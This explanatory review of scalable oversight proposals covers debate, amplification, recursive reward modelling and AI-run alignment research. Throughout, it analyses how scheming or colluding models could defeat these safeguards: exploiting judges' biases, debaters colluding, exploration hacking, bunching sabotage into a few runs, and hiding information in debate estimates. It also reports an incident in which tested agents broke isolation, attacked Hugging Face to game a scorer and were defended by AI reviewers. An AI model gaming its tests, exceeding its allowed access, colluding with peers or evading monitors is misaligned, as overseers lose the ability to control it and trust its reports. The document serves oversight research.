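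In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods working, and concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Exploiting judges, and juries as a defence

A systematic error does more damage when someone looks for it. Suppose people are consistently wrong about 1% of leaf questions. A debater who picks a leaf question at random has a 1% chance of finding one that people get wrong, but a liar who can present a false claim in 100 ways, each leading to a different leaf question, has a 63% chance of finding at least one. The liar doesn't have to know why that version of the claim works, because training rewards whatever wins.

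Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues report that the paper shows systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests diverse juries as a defence. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that a judge's average accuracy is the wrong measure, because judges have to be reliable on the worst question a dishonest debater could lead them to.

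A jury can correct a juror's systematic errors if the other jurors don't share them. If each of nine jurors always gets a particular 10% of questions wrong, and these sets of questions are unrelated, the majority is wrong on only about 0.09% of questions, as if the jurors had erred at random. But on a question that 60% of people get wrong, a jury of nine is wrong about 73% of the time, which is worse than one person, and a liar will look for such questions.

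AI models on the same jury often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from a set of five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. A more varied jury might do better, but to choose one, developers would need to know which questions each model gets wrong, and they don't have that information when they need the verdict.

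Carro and colleagues found some benefit from variety when AI judges discussed a debate. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven identical models, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the varied panels only, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. These panels mixed assigned personas as well as models, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

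Using a jury adds the least human work in debate, where people answer only one leaf question, so having nine jurors instead of one adds only eight votes. A team that worked through the whole tree would need nine votes on every leaf.

### Where the proposals differ

Amplification suffers most when a task can't be split. Without subquestions, the person can only ask a copy of the model the original question, so the team has no advantage over the model and the model has nothing to learn from. Debate loses the step-by-step narrowing that its theory depends on, but an opponent can still give the judge one decisive fact. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique produced almost all of the benefit.

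Recursive reward modelling is least affected when a task can't be split into parts, as long as people can recognise a good result. Only the evaluation has to be split, so the agent can do the task in any way. For example, people can test whether a new training method makes a model faster without dividing its invention into steps. AI-run research on measurable problems also doesn't require splitting the task. If the evaluation can't be split, as with an overall judgment that a model is safe, neither approach has an advantage over ordinary human feedback.

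Human bias is a bigger problem for recursive reward modelling, because the agent is trained to score highly on a reward model that has learned the bias. Helpers could warn people about the bias, but they were also trained on human judgements. Debate also rewards agents for exploiting the judge's bias, but it gives the opponent a reason to expose this. That protects the judge only if people can recognise their own bias once the opponent points it out.

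Amplification is the least likely to exploit people's biases, provided the model only imitates the team. Its training copies those biases into the next model but doesn't reward finding more of them. If people get 1% of leaf questions wrong, the error rate among the leaf answers stays at about 1%. A conclusion that rests on most of the evidence can still be right, but one that needs every leaf answer to be right, as with the tree of 243 questions, probably won't be. AI-run research can avoid some biases by settling questions with experiments, but people still choose what the experiments measure, and a biased choice affects every result that follows.

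## What happens to each proposal if the models scheme or share the same faults?

Human bias would distort all four proposals even if every model did its best. Now suppose the underlying model has a hidden aim, to get developers to deploy a successor that shares its goals, and pursues it whenever it expects to get away with it. Each proposal uses several AI systems, which developers often build from one model. If that model is scheming, both debaters, every copy in an amplification team, every helper in a recursive reward modelling chain or all the AI researchers may be scheming too.

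In the example of the flawed report on deception, such a model would benefit if people overlooked the leaked test scenarios, because the report makes an unsafe model look safe.

### One hidden aim in four proposals

Debate can work even if the debaters are selfish. A debater that cares only about winning will expose the leak if that wins the debate, so copies that share this fault still compete. Debate can fail when both care more about something outside the debate, such as which model gets deployed. The opponent can then attack the report's wording without mentioning the leak, and the judge sees what looks like a real contest.

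In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving explained the value of an equally able opponent with the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who wrote clauses giving himself power into state bills. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. A rival as able as Moses would have pointed them out in time. But the rival would also have to be opposed to Moses, since one who stood to gain from the same clauses might have said nothing.

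Two debaters can't raise their combined reward by colluding, because one side gains what the other loses. If they win equally often, each gets half the reward on average, whatever they say. A debater that exposed the collusion would win more often, so training should reinforce doing so, provided a debater sometimes tries it.

The judge could also be compromised. Buhl and colleagues have a model simulate the human judge, and they consider the risk that this model would deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. They propose using tests to argue that the judge model is incapable of such deception, but they leave open whether this argument could succeed for a very capable judge model.

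In amplification, the copies pursue the hidden aim through their answers to sub-questions. A copy that finds the leaked scenarios reports no match, and no other copy is rewarded for contradicting it. Splitting the question gives some protection, because a copy has to work out which answer serves its aim, and one that compares two short texts may be unable to tell that they belong to a safety review. But if the texts look like tests for deception, every copy that sees them may lie, even if the copies never communicate.

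The next model learns to imitate the team's wrong answer, and even correct answers might pass on the fault. Irving described subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for owls generates a series of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference. If hidden aims can spread this way, people could check every sub-answer, find no mistake and still train a successor with the same aim.

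In recursive reward modelling, a scheming helper only has to bias the scores slightly. Suppose it consistently describes reports with weak tests a little more favourably than equally well-written reports with strong ones. No single evaluation would look suspicious, but reinforcement learning responds to small, consistent differences, so over thousands of comparisons the new agent would learn to write reports with weak tests, even if it had no hidden aim of its own.

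The plan for AI-run alignment research that Bowkis and colleagues describe starts with an Agent 0 that is not scheming, so it can't begin as intended if the models scheme. Even a small doubt about Agent 0 limits how much its work can reassure anyone. Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that Agent 0 is scheming, and Agent 0 estimates from its research that there is a 1% chance that Agent 1 is. If a scheming Agent 0 would always produce a scheming successor and still report 1%, the real risk is about 6% (95% of 1%, plus 5%). More research by Agent 0 can't bring the risk below 5% unless people can check the work independently. Tests of whether current models sabotage research can lower the initial 5%, but only to the extent that they would catch a schemer.

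### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model answer the same question several times and strengthens the answers that score above the group's average. If the answers are all identical, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result.

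Collusion between debaters could survive training if they betray each other rarely enough. If a debater betrays its partner in one debate out of 100, then 100,000 training debates contain about 1,000 betrayals for training to reinforce. If it does so once in a million debates, there is about a 10% chance that the training debates contain any.

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately acts to control how training changes it. It may even score highly, for example by choosing only those high-scoring answers that fit its preferences, so that training never changes those preferences. Reward hacking, by contrast, need not be deliberate, and sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

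To do this, a model must know that it is in training and that its answers shape its later behaviour. It must also be inclined to think strategically about this, able to form a workable plan and willing to act on it, and the plan must survive training. Jang and colleagues taught models to underperform on selected biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to restore the abilities with reinforcement learning. The models successfully resisted while still doing well on related tasks. This is evidence that resistance can survive training, but because the researchers taught the models the strategy, it doesn't show whether a model would adopt it by itself.

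Current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back if they know enough about their training. They do so more often when they discover this information in their environment than when it is given in the prompt. According to Jang and colleagues, the main thing the models lack is the tendency to act on this reasoning.

Simple forms of exploration hacking are also detectable. Monitors with access to the models' reasoning detected the resisting models, as did monitors with access only to their actions. Adding random noise to the models' weights also revealed them. Training the models to imitate worked examples quickly restored the hidden abilities, but developers may not have good examples for tasks that people can't do.

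Exploration hacking threatens every proposal that relies on training to find the best-rewarded behaviour. A debater might never use a counterargument that it is hiding from people. An agent in recursive reward modelling might avoid some of the outputs people would score highest. An AI doing alignment research might hide its skill at detecting misaligned models. Amplification is less exposed if the model only imitates the team's answers, but copies of the model help write those answers. Jang and colleagues mention a related danger, generalisation hacking, in which a model writes training examples that pass inspection but make the model trained on them behave differently in new situations.

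Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. They don't yet know how to get a robust one and call this a major gap. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much reward the model in training should have been able to find. This approach has the advantage that nobody has to define scheming. But a model that consistently favours some answers over others that earn the same reward isn't passing up any reward, so it could satisfy the guarantee. To prevent this, the reward would have to distinguish between those answers.

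### Copies that act together

People often assume, without saying so, that AI systems fail independently. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, a "checker" version of the research agent's model debates each finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false claim, the chance of all five debates missing it would be 1 in 100,000. But if the checker can't recognise the flaw, or schemes to hide it, all five may miss it.

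Copies of a model can share a blind spot even if they have no hidden aim. Irving recalled that a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, seemed superhuman when it played against itself and its predecessors, but then lost badly to a human. The developers could correct the problem because an outside player could beat the program. Two debaters trained against each other could develop a similar weakness, and if their work is beyond human ability, there may be no outsider who can expose it.

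An incident in July 2026 provides evidence that copies of a model can cooperate. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

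Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Their written reasoning expressed a general inclination to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

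The incident in the hacking test doesn't show that a copy would deliberately lose a debate it could win. A debater can win only if its opponent loses, whereas one agent's success in the test didn't harm the others. Many of the agents that took risks for the group also had little to lose, because other agents recruited those that had almost exhausted their budget or believed they were already disqualified.

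It does show that copies can cooperate on something they know isn't allowed, even if they have no hidden long-term aim. Developers can't keep debaters apart, because debaters have to read each other's arguments, and GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement suggests that using two different models wouldn't guarantee that they oppose each other either. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour, but METR did not investigate this. If so, training models to oppose each other could make them behave differently, but developers would still have to ask what happens when they train the same model for teamwork elsewhere.

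The investigators faced a similar problem. They had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer did not clearly identify this as deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change. METR found no specific lies in these analyses but could not rule them out. The reviewers may simply have shared the bias of AI judges towards models like themselves.

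Buhl and colleagues note that copies of a model may be able to coordinate even without communicating, because they are based on the same system, so each could use its own reasoning to predict what the others would do.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

A common cause is a single fault that makes several safeguards fail at once. Suppose developers have four safeguards against deploying a dangerous model, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or once in 10,000 cases.

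Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from one shared fault. The shared fault then occurs in 5% of cases and defeats all four safeguards. In the other 95%, each safeguard has a separate failure rate r, chosen so that its total failure rate is still 10%:

0.05 + 0.95r = 0.10, so r ≈ 0.053.

The chance that all four fail is 0.05 + 0.95r<sup>4</sup>, or about 5%. That is 500 times the chance if they failed independently, although each safeguard on its own is as reliable as before.

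| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared fault | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

Even if only 1% of the failures have a shared origin, all four safeguards are about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if failures were independent. Adding safeguards with the same fault hardly helps. If 50% of the failures have a shared origin and three safeguards have already failed, the fourth fails 99.7% of the time. A fifth with the same weakness would leave the chance that every safeguard fails at about 5%. One that failed 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut it to 1.5%, so a less reliable safeguard can be more valuable if it doesn't share the others' weakness.

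Developers could look for a common cause of safeguard failures by planting faults and counting how often the safeguards miss the same ones, which could reveal a shared blind spot. But if the common cause is scheming, the models may recognise the test and so catch the planted faults. The failures that remain would then look rare and unrelated.

### Combining evidence that shares an assumption

The same problem affects evidence. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how models behave. They trace the links between papers to three sources. The agents that write the papers share weights, training data and training methods. The human reviewers share biases. The research also shares methods, assumptions and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown.

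Comparing papers in pairs can miss a link between them. Suppose two unrelated papers each have a 50% chance of being misleading, and a third is misleading exactly when the first two are both misleading or both sound. Knowing whether one paper is misleading then doesn't help predict whether any other one is. But all three are misleading 25% of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent.

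A new model can also change the links between papers. Many papers might assume that models can't manipulate how training changes them (gradient hacking). If the new model learns to do this, all those papers fail at once, including ones that had seemed unrelated.

Current protocols don't handle evidence that rests on a shared theory well, because they assume that combining the parts is straightforward. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so a debater can win by showing the judge one false step. In an overconfident safety assessment, every paper may be sound on its own while relying on the same theory as the others. A debater could point this out, but the judge would still have to decide how much to lower the estimate of safety. Amplification leaves that decision to the person who combines the sub-answers, and recursive reward modelling leaves it to the person who scores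 the assessment.

Prover-estimator debate goes further because the estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers, so it can represent links between them. But this may take computation that grows exponentially with the number of papers. The prover also has to break the assessment into subclaims whose answers settle it, which may be impossible when the question is how much a body of evidence should count.

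Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a method from safety engineering to map the links between pieces of evidence as a network of probabilities, though people can only map links that they or their AI assistants have noticed. They also propose having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to review and fewer links to consider. But if both agents accept the same mistaken theory, the second could predict the original conclusions perfectly from studies that repeat the mistake.

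### When faults stay contained

Copies of a model don't necessarily act together just because they share weights. The agents in the July incident sometimes coordinated badly and came into conflict. Some faults also lead to caution instead of harm. For example, prover-estimator debate gives no answer to a question that has no stable argument.

Buhl and colleagues also try to contain deliberate sabotage. They reset the data centre after each run so that the agent can't build on earlier sabotage, and they argue that ruining a research paper undetected would take several bad actions in the same run. Suppose a run has 200 actions, 1% of the agent's actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If bad actions occur at random, only about one run in 25,000 has ten or more.

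A scheming agent could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. If it takes ten bad actions in one run out of five and none in the others, its average error rate is still 1%, but it sabotages 20% of the runs. It doesn't need to remember earlier runs to do this, because it can decide at random in each run, with a one-in-five chance of sabotage. So a low average error rate protects developers only if they can also rule out this kind of bunching.

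How much this matters depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, written mainly by Edmund Lau from a talk Irving gave in October 2025, describes two extremes. In "Adversaria", alignment is a contest with an adversary. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they wanted, so one weakness can be fatal and a partial solution may create false confidence. In "Basinland", alignment is a search for training that leads to good behaviour. A model that starts close enough to a good outcome tends to move towards it, so training can tolerate small errors, and several partial solutions can combine into one that works.

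In the four-safeguard calculation, independent safeguards would stop all but one fault in 10,000. That holds in Basinland, where faults aren't aimed at the safeguards' weaknesses. In Adversaria, a system that can find the one fault that passes all four will use it every time, so independence offers much less protection.

Irving doesn't know which world is closer to the truth, and the answer may depend on how developers train and deploy their models. The July incident has features of both. The agents searched persistently for a gap between the scorer and the intended task, as systems in Adversaria would. But METR says that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat, and developers can try to remove such tasks.

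Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes developers can at least set up training so that a model close enough to good behaviour stays there. Models could then help to supervise their successors without passing on ever larger errors. But training could have this property without developers knowing it, and they can't safely find out by trial and error.

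## Can one proposal supply the trust that another lacks?

Combining two proposals can remove a trust assumption, but usually replaces it with others. For example, AI-run alignment research needs a reason to trust the agents, and debate might provide one by training them to be honest. Developers would then have to show that the debate training had worked, instead of showing that the agents aren't scheming. This helps only if the new assumptions are easier to test or do less harm when they are false.

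### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues set out this combination as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. One copy of their AI system advises staff but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, does research in the sealed data centre and sends out papers. The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims:

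1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that error rate without an unacceptable outcome.

To defend the claim about equilibrium, developers need to show that models with realistic computing power can play the game well and that ordinary training finds such models. They can see when rewards stop rising, but they can't tell from this whether the debaters have reached the equilibrium, got stuck on worse strategies or held back on purpose. Buhl and colleagues treat holding back as the main danger, though they call this "mostly a hunch".

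For the claim about honesty, debate is compared with an imaginary procedure that sets out every possible argument and counterargument and has judges assess every path. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that requires stable arguments and a way to deal with obfuscated ones. The procedure also has to be right nearly always, but it can go wrong even with competent judges. An agent might define deception as "stating a falsehood" in one subclaim and as "any attempt to mislead" in another. Judges who each see only one subclaim would accept it and miss the change in definition. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not yet guard against it.

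The claim about deployment relies on debating every answer and action and retraining the agent at short intervals with the same reward. Developers then don't have to assume that good behaviour in training carries over to new work, but they do have to assume that the updates come often enough and reach every copy, and that the agent can't tamper with them.

Only the claim about tolerance deals with scheming directly. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent uses every error as harmfully as it can, then argue that the agent can't make enough errors in one run to ruin a paper without being detected. They don't think current techniques can support the whole argument.

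### How much harm can one decision do?

The claim about tolerance uses a condition that Paul Christiano described in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Three quantities define it:

- ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. (It has nothing to do with the ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate.)
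- k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has trained on the results of a decision.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, below a constant times

ρ · k · √T.

Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision wastes at most one hour of work, and retraining lags ten decisions behind. After 10,000 decisions, the system has wasted at most 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 hours. After a million decisions, the limit is 10,000 hours, so the limit on the average loss per decision has fallen from six minutes to 36 seconds. The system still makes mistakes whenever its work changes, but it learns from them before they waste much time.

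Christiano's formula assumes a training signal that scores every decision correctly. Debate misses some errors, so Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of answers that are still wrong at the equilibrium. The table continues the example with ε′ at 1%.

| Decisions | Loss while learning (hours) | Loss from remaining errors (hours) | Average loss per decision (hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
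| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

This limit on the average loss stays above 0.01 hours however long the system runs, because retraining can't correct an error that the debates reward.

Mathematicians have proved limits of the √T kind only for convex training problems, which have no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expected something similar to hold and said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

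Low stakes also don't guarantee a good outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. He writes that if people can't understand the steps, the situation can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces".

### Is alignment research low-stakes?

Much of the daily work in alignment research is probably low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues' sample tasks include choosing a rule for storing an agent's working context and improving a method for making a model forget something. A mistake in either would mostly waste time.

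If acting on a mistaken conclusion that a new model is safe to deploy could do damage worth ten million hours of work, the limit after 10,000 decisions rises from 1,000 hours to ten billion hours. The formula uses the worst decision the system can make, so one such decision makes the guarantee useless.

Retraining may not help either, because if the debates wrongly approve a safety assessment, the next update rewards the agent for writing it. Evidence from outside the debates is hard to get safely. The forum post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback, and the most direct feedback would come from releasing the model.

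In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving imagined that alignment research and research on making models more capable each fail 20% of the time with each new superintelligent model. Developers can recover from a failure in capabilities research but not from one in alignment research. At that rate, they would get through five new models without an alignment failure only about a third of the time.

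Buhl and colleagues still think that early research agents, used carefully, could do essential alignment work in a low-stakes setting. This is reasonable if people make the deployment decision and treat each paper as one piece of evidence among many. If a paper can move the estimated risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, one wrong paper won't get a dangerous model approved. But fifty papers with the same fault could move the estimate by five points, and Bowkis and colleagues expect research agents to share such errors even when they aren't scheming. The safety case also excludes questions that involve value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, so it might justify using the agent's research as evidence but doesn't cover the decision to deploy.

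For higher-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many actions and checking them before it takes any. They also hope that the worst errors are the easiest for people to spot, in which case the errors that remain would be minor. They are far from confident in either idea.

### What replaces the assumption about scheming?

If the four claims hold, developers can use an agent that may be scheming, because it can't do too much damage. But they have to assume that the agent does not hold back in training, that correct answers have stable arguments, and that human input is good enough.

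| New assumption | A possible test | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not hold back in training | Teach other models to hold back and see whether the checks catch them | Training looks finished while the agent keeps dishonest strategies |
| Correct answers have stable arguments | Change some sub-answers in small arguments and see whether the conclusions change | Debate gives no answer to some questions |
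| Human input is good enough | Compare people's verdicts with known answers | Training rewards false answers |

Stability looks the easiest to test because a failure is fairly easy to notice, and a failure mainly makes debate less useful. But Buhl and colleagues don't yet know what evidence would establish stability, and large arguments may be more fragile than the small ones that researchers can work through in full.

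Holding back is harder to test for, but researchers can look for it without first settling what the agent wants. They can also practise on models they have taught to resist training, as Jang and colleagues did. Even a perfect test would help little if the reward were bad, because an agent that explores thoroughly would then find better ways to exploit the judge.

Human input is the hardest of the three, because researchers can measure people's errors only on questions with known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect it to be one of the most difficult parts of the safety case. AI-run alignment research has the same problem even without debate. Adding debate therefore makes the agent's motives matter less, but it doesn't reduce the dependence on human judgment, and it adds assumptions about arguments and training.

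### True answers in the service of a hidden aim

The exchange may also leave more of the original assumption in place than it seems to. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and a scheming agent can often pursue its aim without giving a wrong one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses debaters that win with acceptable arguments but choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, they might select which true claims to present, or in what order.

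The mathematical example uses doubly-efficient debate, where the judge has to tolerate small errors in a debater's estimates. When K is 1, the judge accepts an estimate that differs from the sampled human verdicts by less than 1/600. A debater could report every probability slightly too high if some unrelated fact is true and slightly too low if it is false. Each estimate reveals very little about that fact, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the verdict stays correct.

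Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for the trick, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't rule out hidden information in the debate. They also measured only the information in the transcript, which bears on what a debater could do. They did not show that a trained model would hide a message there or that the message would influence a judge.

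A more ordinary version of the problem involves no code. In the example of the flawed report, suppose that the data are clean but the test scenarios are unlike the model's real work. An agent trying to get the model deployed could accurately report the fall in deception and describe the scenarios in an appendix, without mentioning that the scenarios limit what the result shows. A debater asked whether the paper contains an untrue claim would find none. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that misleading but true statements might get through. Debating the agent's actions while it prepares the paper reduces the risk somewhat, but they think other methods may be necessary.

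### Who checks an improved method of checking?

Conversely, AI agents could do the research that makes debate more reliable. Carlsmith thinks agents could run many experiments on oversight methods, including methods that no person has thought of but that people can test once an agent proposes them.

But the agents have so far done best on problems with a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues count scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

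Suppose that an agent invents a new debate rule that raises judges' accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 70% to 80%. People can confirm this from the answer key, whatever the agent's motives. But they want to use the rule to judge safety assessments, which have no answer key, so they need a reason to think that the improvement carries over. The agent can write a report arguing that it does. If people judge this report with the old rule, they depend on the method they were trying to improve. If they use the new rule, a flaw in it could help get the report approved.

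Carlsmith notices a similar circle in the plan to build a first safe AI researcher. He expects that building it won't require conceptual advances beyond what people can make alone. If it did, they would need help from something other than the safe researcher, which wouldn't exist yet.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that if developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, they could let it supervise the training of all its predecessors, perhaps with the algorithms that companies use today. But the weaker models come first and have to supervise the stronger ones. Companies can adjust their oversight methods while people can still check the results. He worries that they will unknowingly settle on a method that stops working once people can no longer do so.

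Fully formal proofs reduce the need for trust, because software can check them no matter who wrote them. Such a check would have exposed the error in the first version of the prover-estimator theorem. But people still have to judge by other means whether real arguments about AI safety meet the corrected definition of stability, and whether training produces debaters like those in the proof.

### A portfolio of theory and experiment

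Irving co-founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation launched in 2026, partly to develop this kind of theory. Its other founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Coefficient Giving has promised it up to $160 million, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs.

Resolution argues for pursuing many approaches at once because no single one is likely to succeed. If it pursued five approaches, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%. But Resolution plans to rely heavily on AI agents for all of its research, and it isn't confident that this will work in time, even if the agents aren't scheming. Suppose that automation has a 50% chance of working, that every approach fails without it, and that each has an independent 40%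 chance with it. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%.

A portfolio also allows one field to fill a gap in another. Debate is useless if training never reaches its safe equilibria. This is the main gap in Buhl and colleagues' claim about equilibrium, and Resolution hopes that theories of learning can fill it by showing which equilibria training does reach.

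The argument for combining theory with experiment is that each can screen out false progress that the other misses. Suppose agents produce 100 ideas, ten of them sound, and a test passes 80% of sound ideas and 20% of unsound ones. That test leaves eight sound ideas and 18 unsound. A second, independent test with the same error rates leaves about six sound ideas and four unsound. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (Resolution, 2026) adds that theory has more sources of ground truth than "empirical metric climbing". Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, but it doesn't expect to prove that real neural networks are safe.

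Irving says the large AI companies do hardly any theory. He says they plan to train models to have a good character, use models to supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, told him in about 2018 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving thinks the companies' approach could work, and he understands its appeal, because experiments have worked well in machine learning for decades. Companies can also experiment on the most capable existing models, the closest available thing to a superintelligence.

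Irving objected that all of this evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, and that behaviour may change abruptly once people can't supervise them. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. After his team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would not make such a crude mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but didn't think companies should rely on it as much as they do. He pointed out that deployed models still hack their rewards after years of effort to stop it. He also mentioned an OpenAI paper in which training on some kinds of good behaviour improved others, which supports the companies' view.

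Neither side can test its central assumption in advance. The companies assume that what they learn from today's models will hold for much stronger ones, and Resolution assumes that its simplified mathematical models capture what will matter about those stronger systems. These assumptions could fail for different reasons, which is a reason to fund both kinds of work, but not to rely on either when deploying a superintelligence. If none of its approaches succeeds, Resolution hopes at least to publish precise accounts of the obstacles, which could help persuade companies and governments to slow down.
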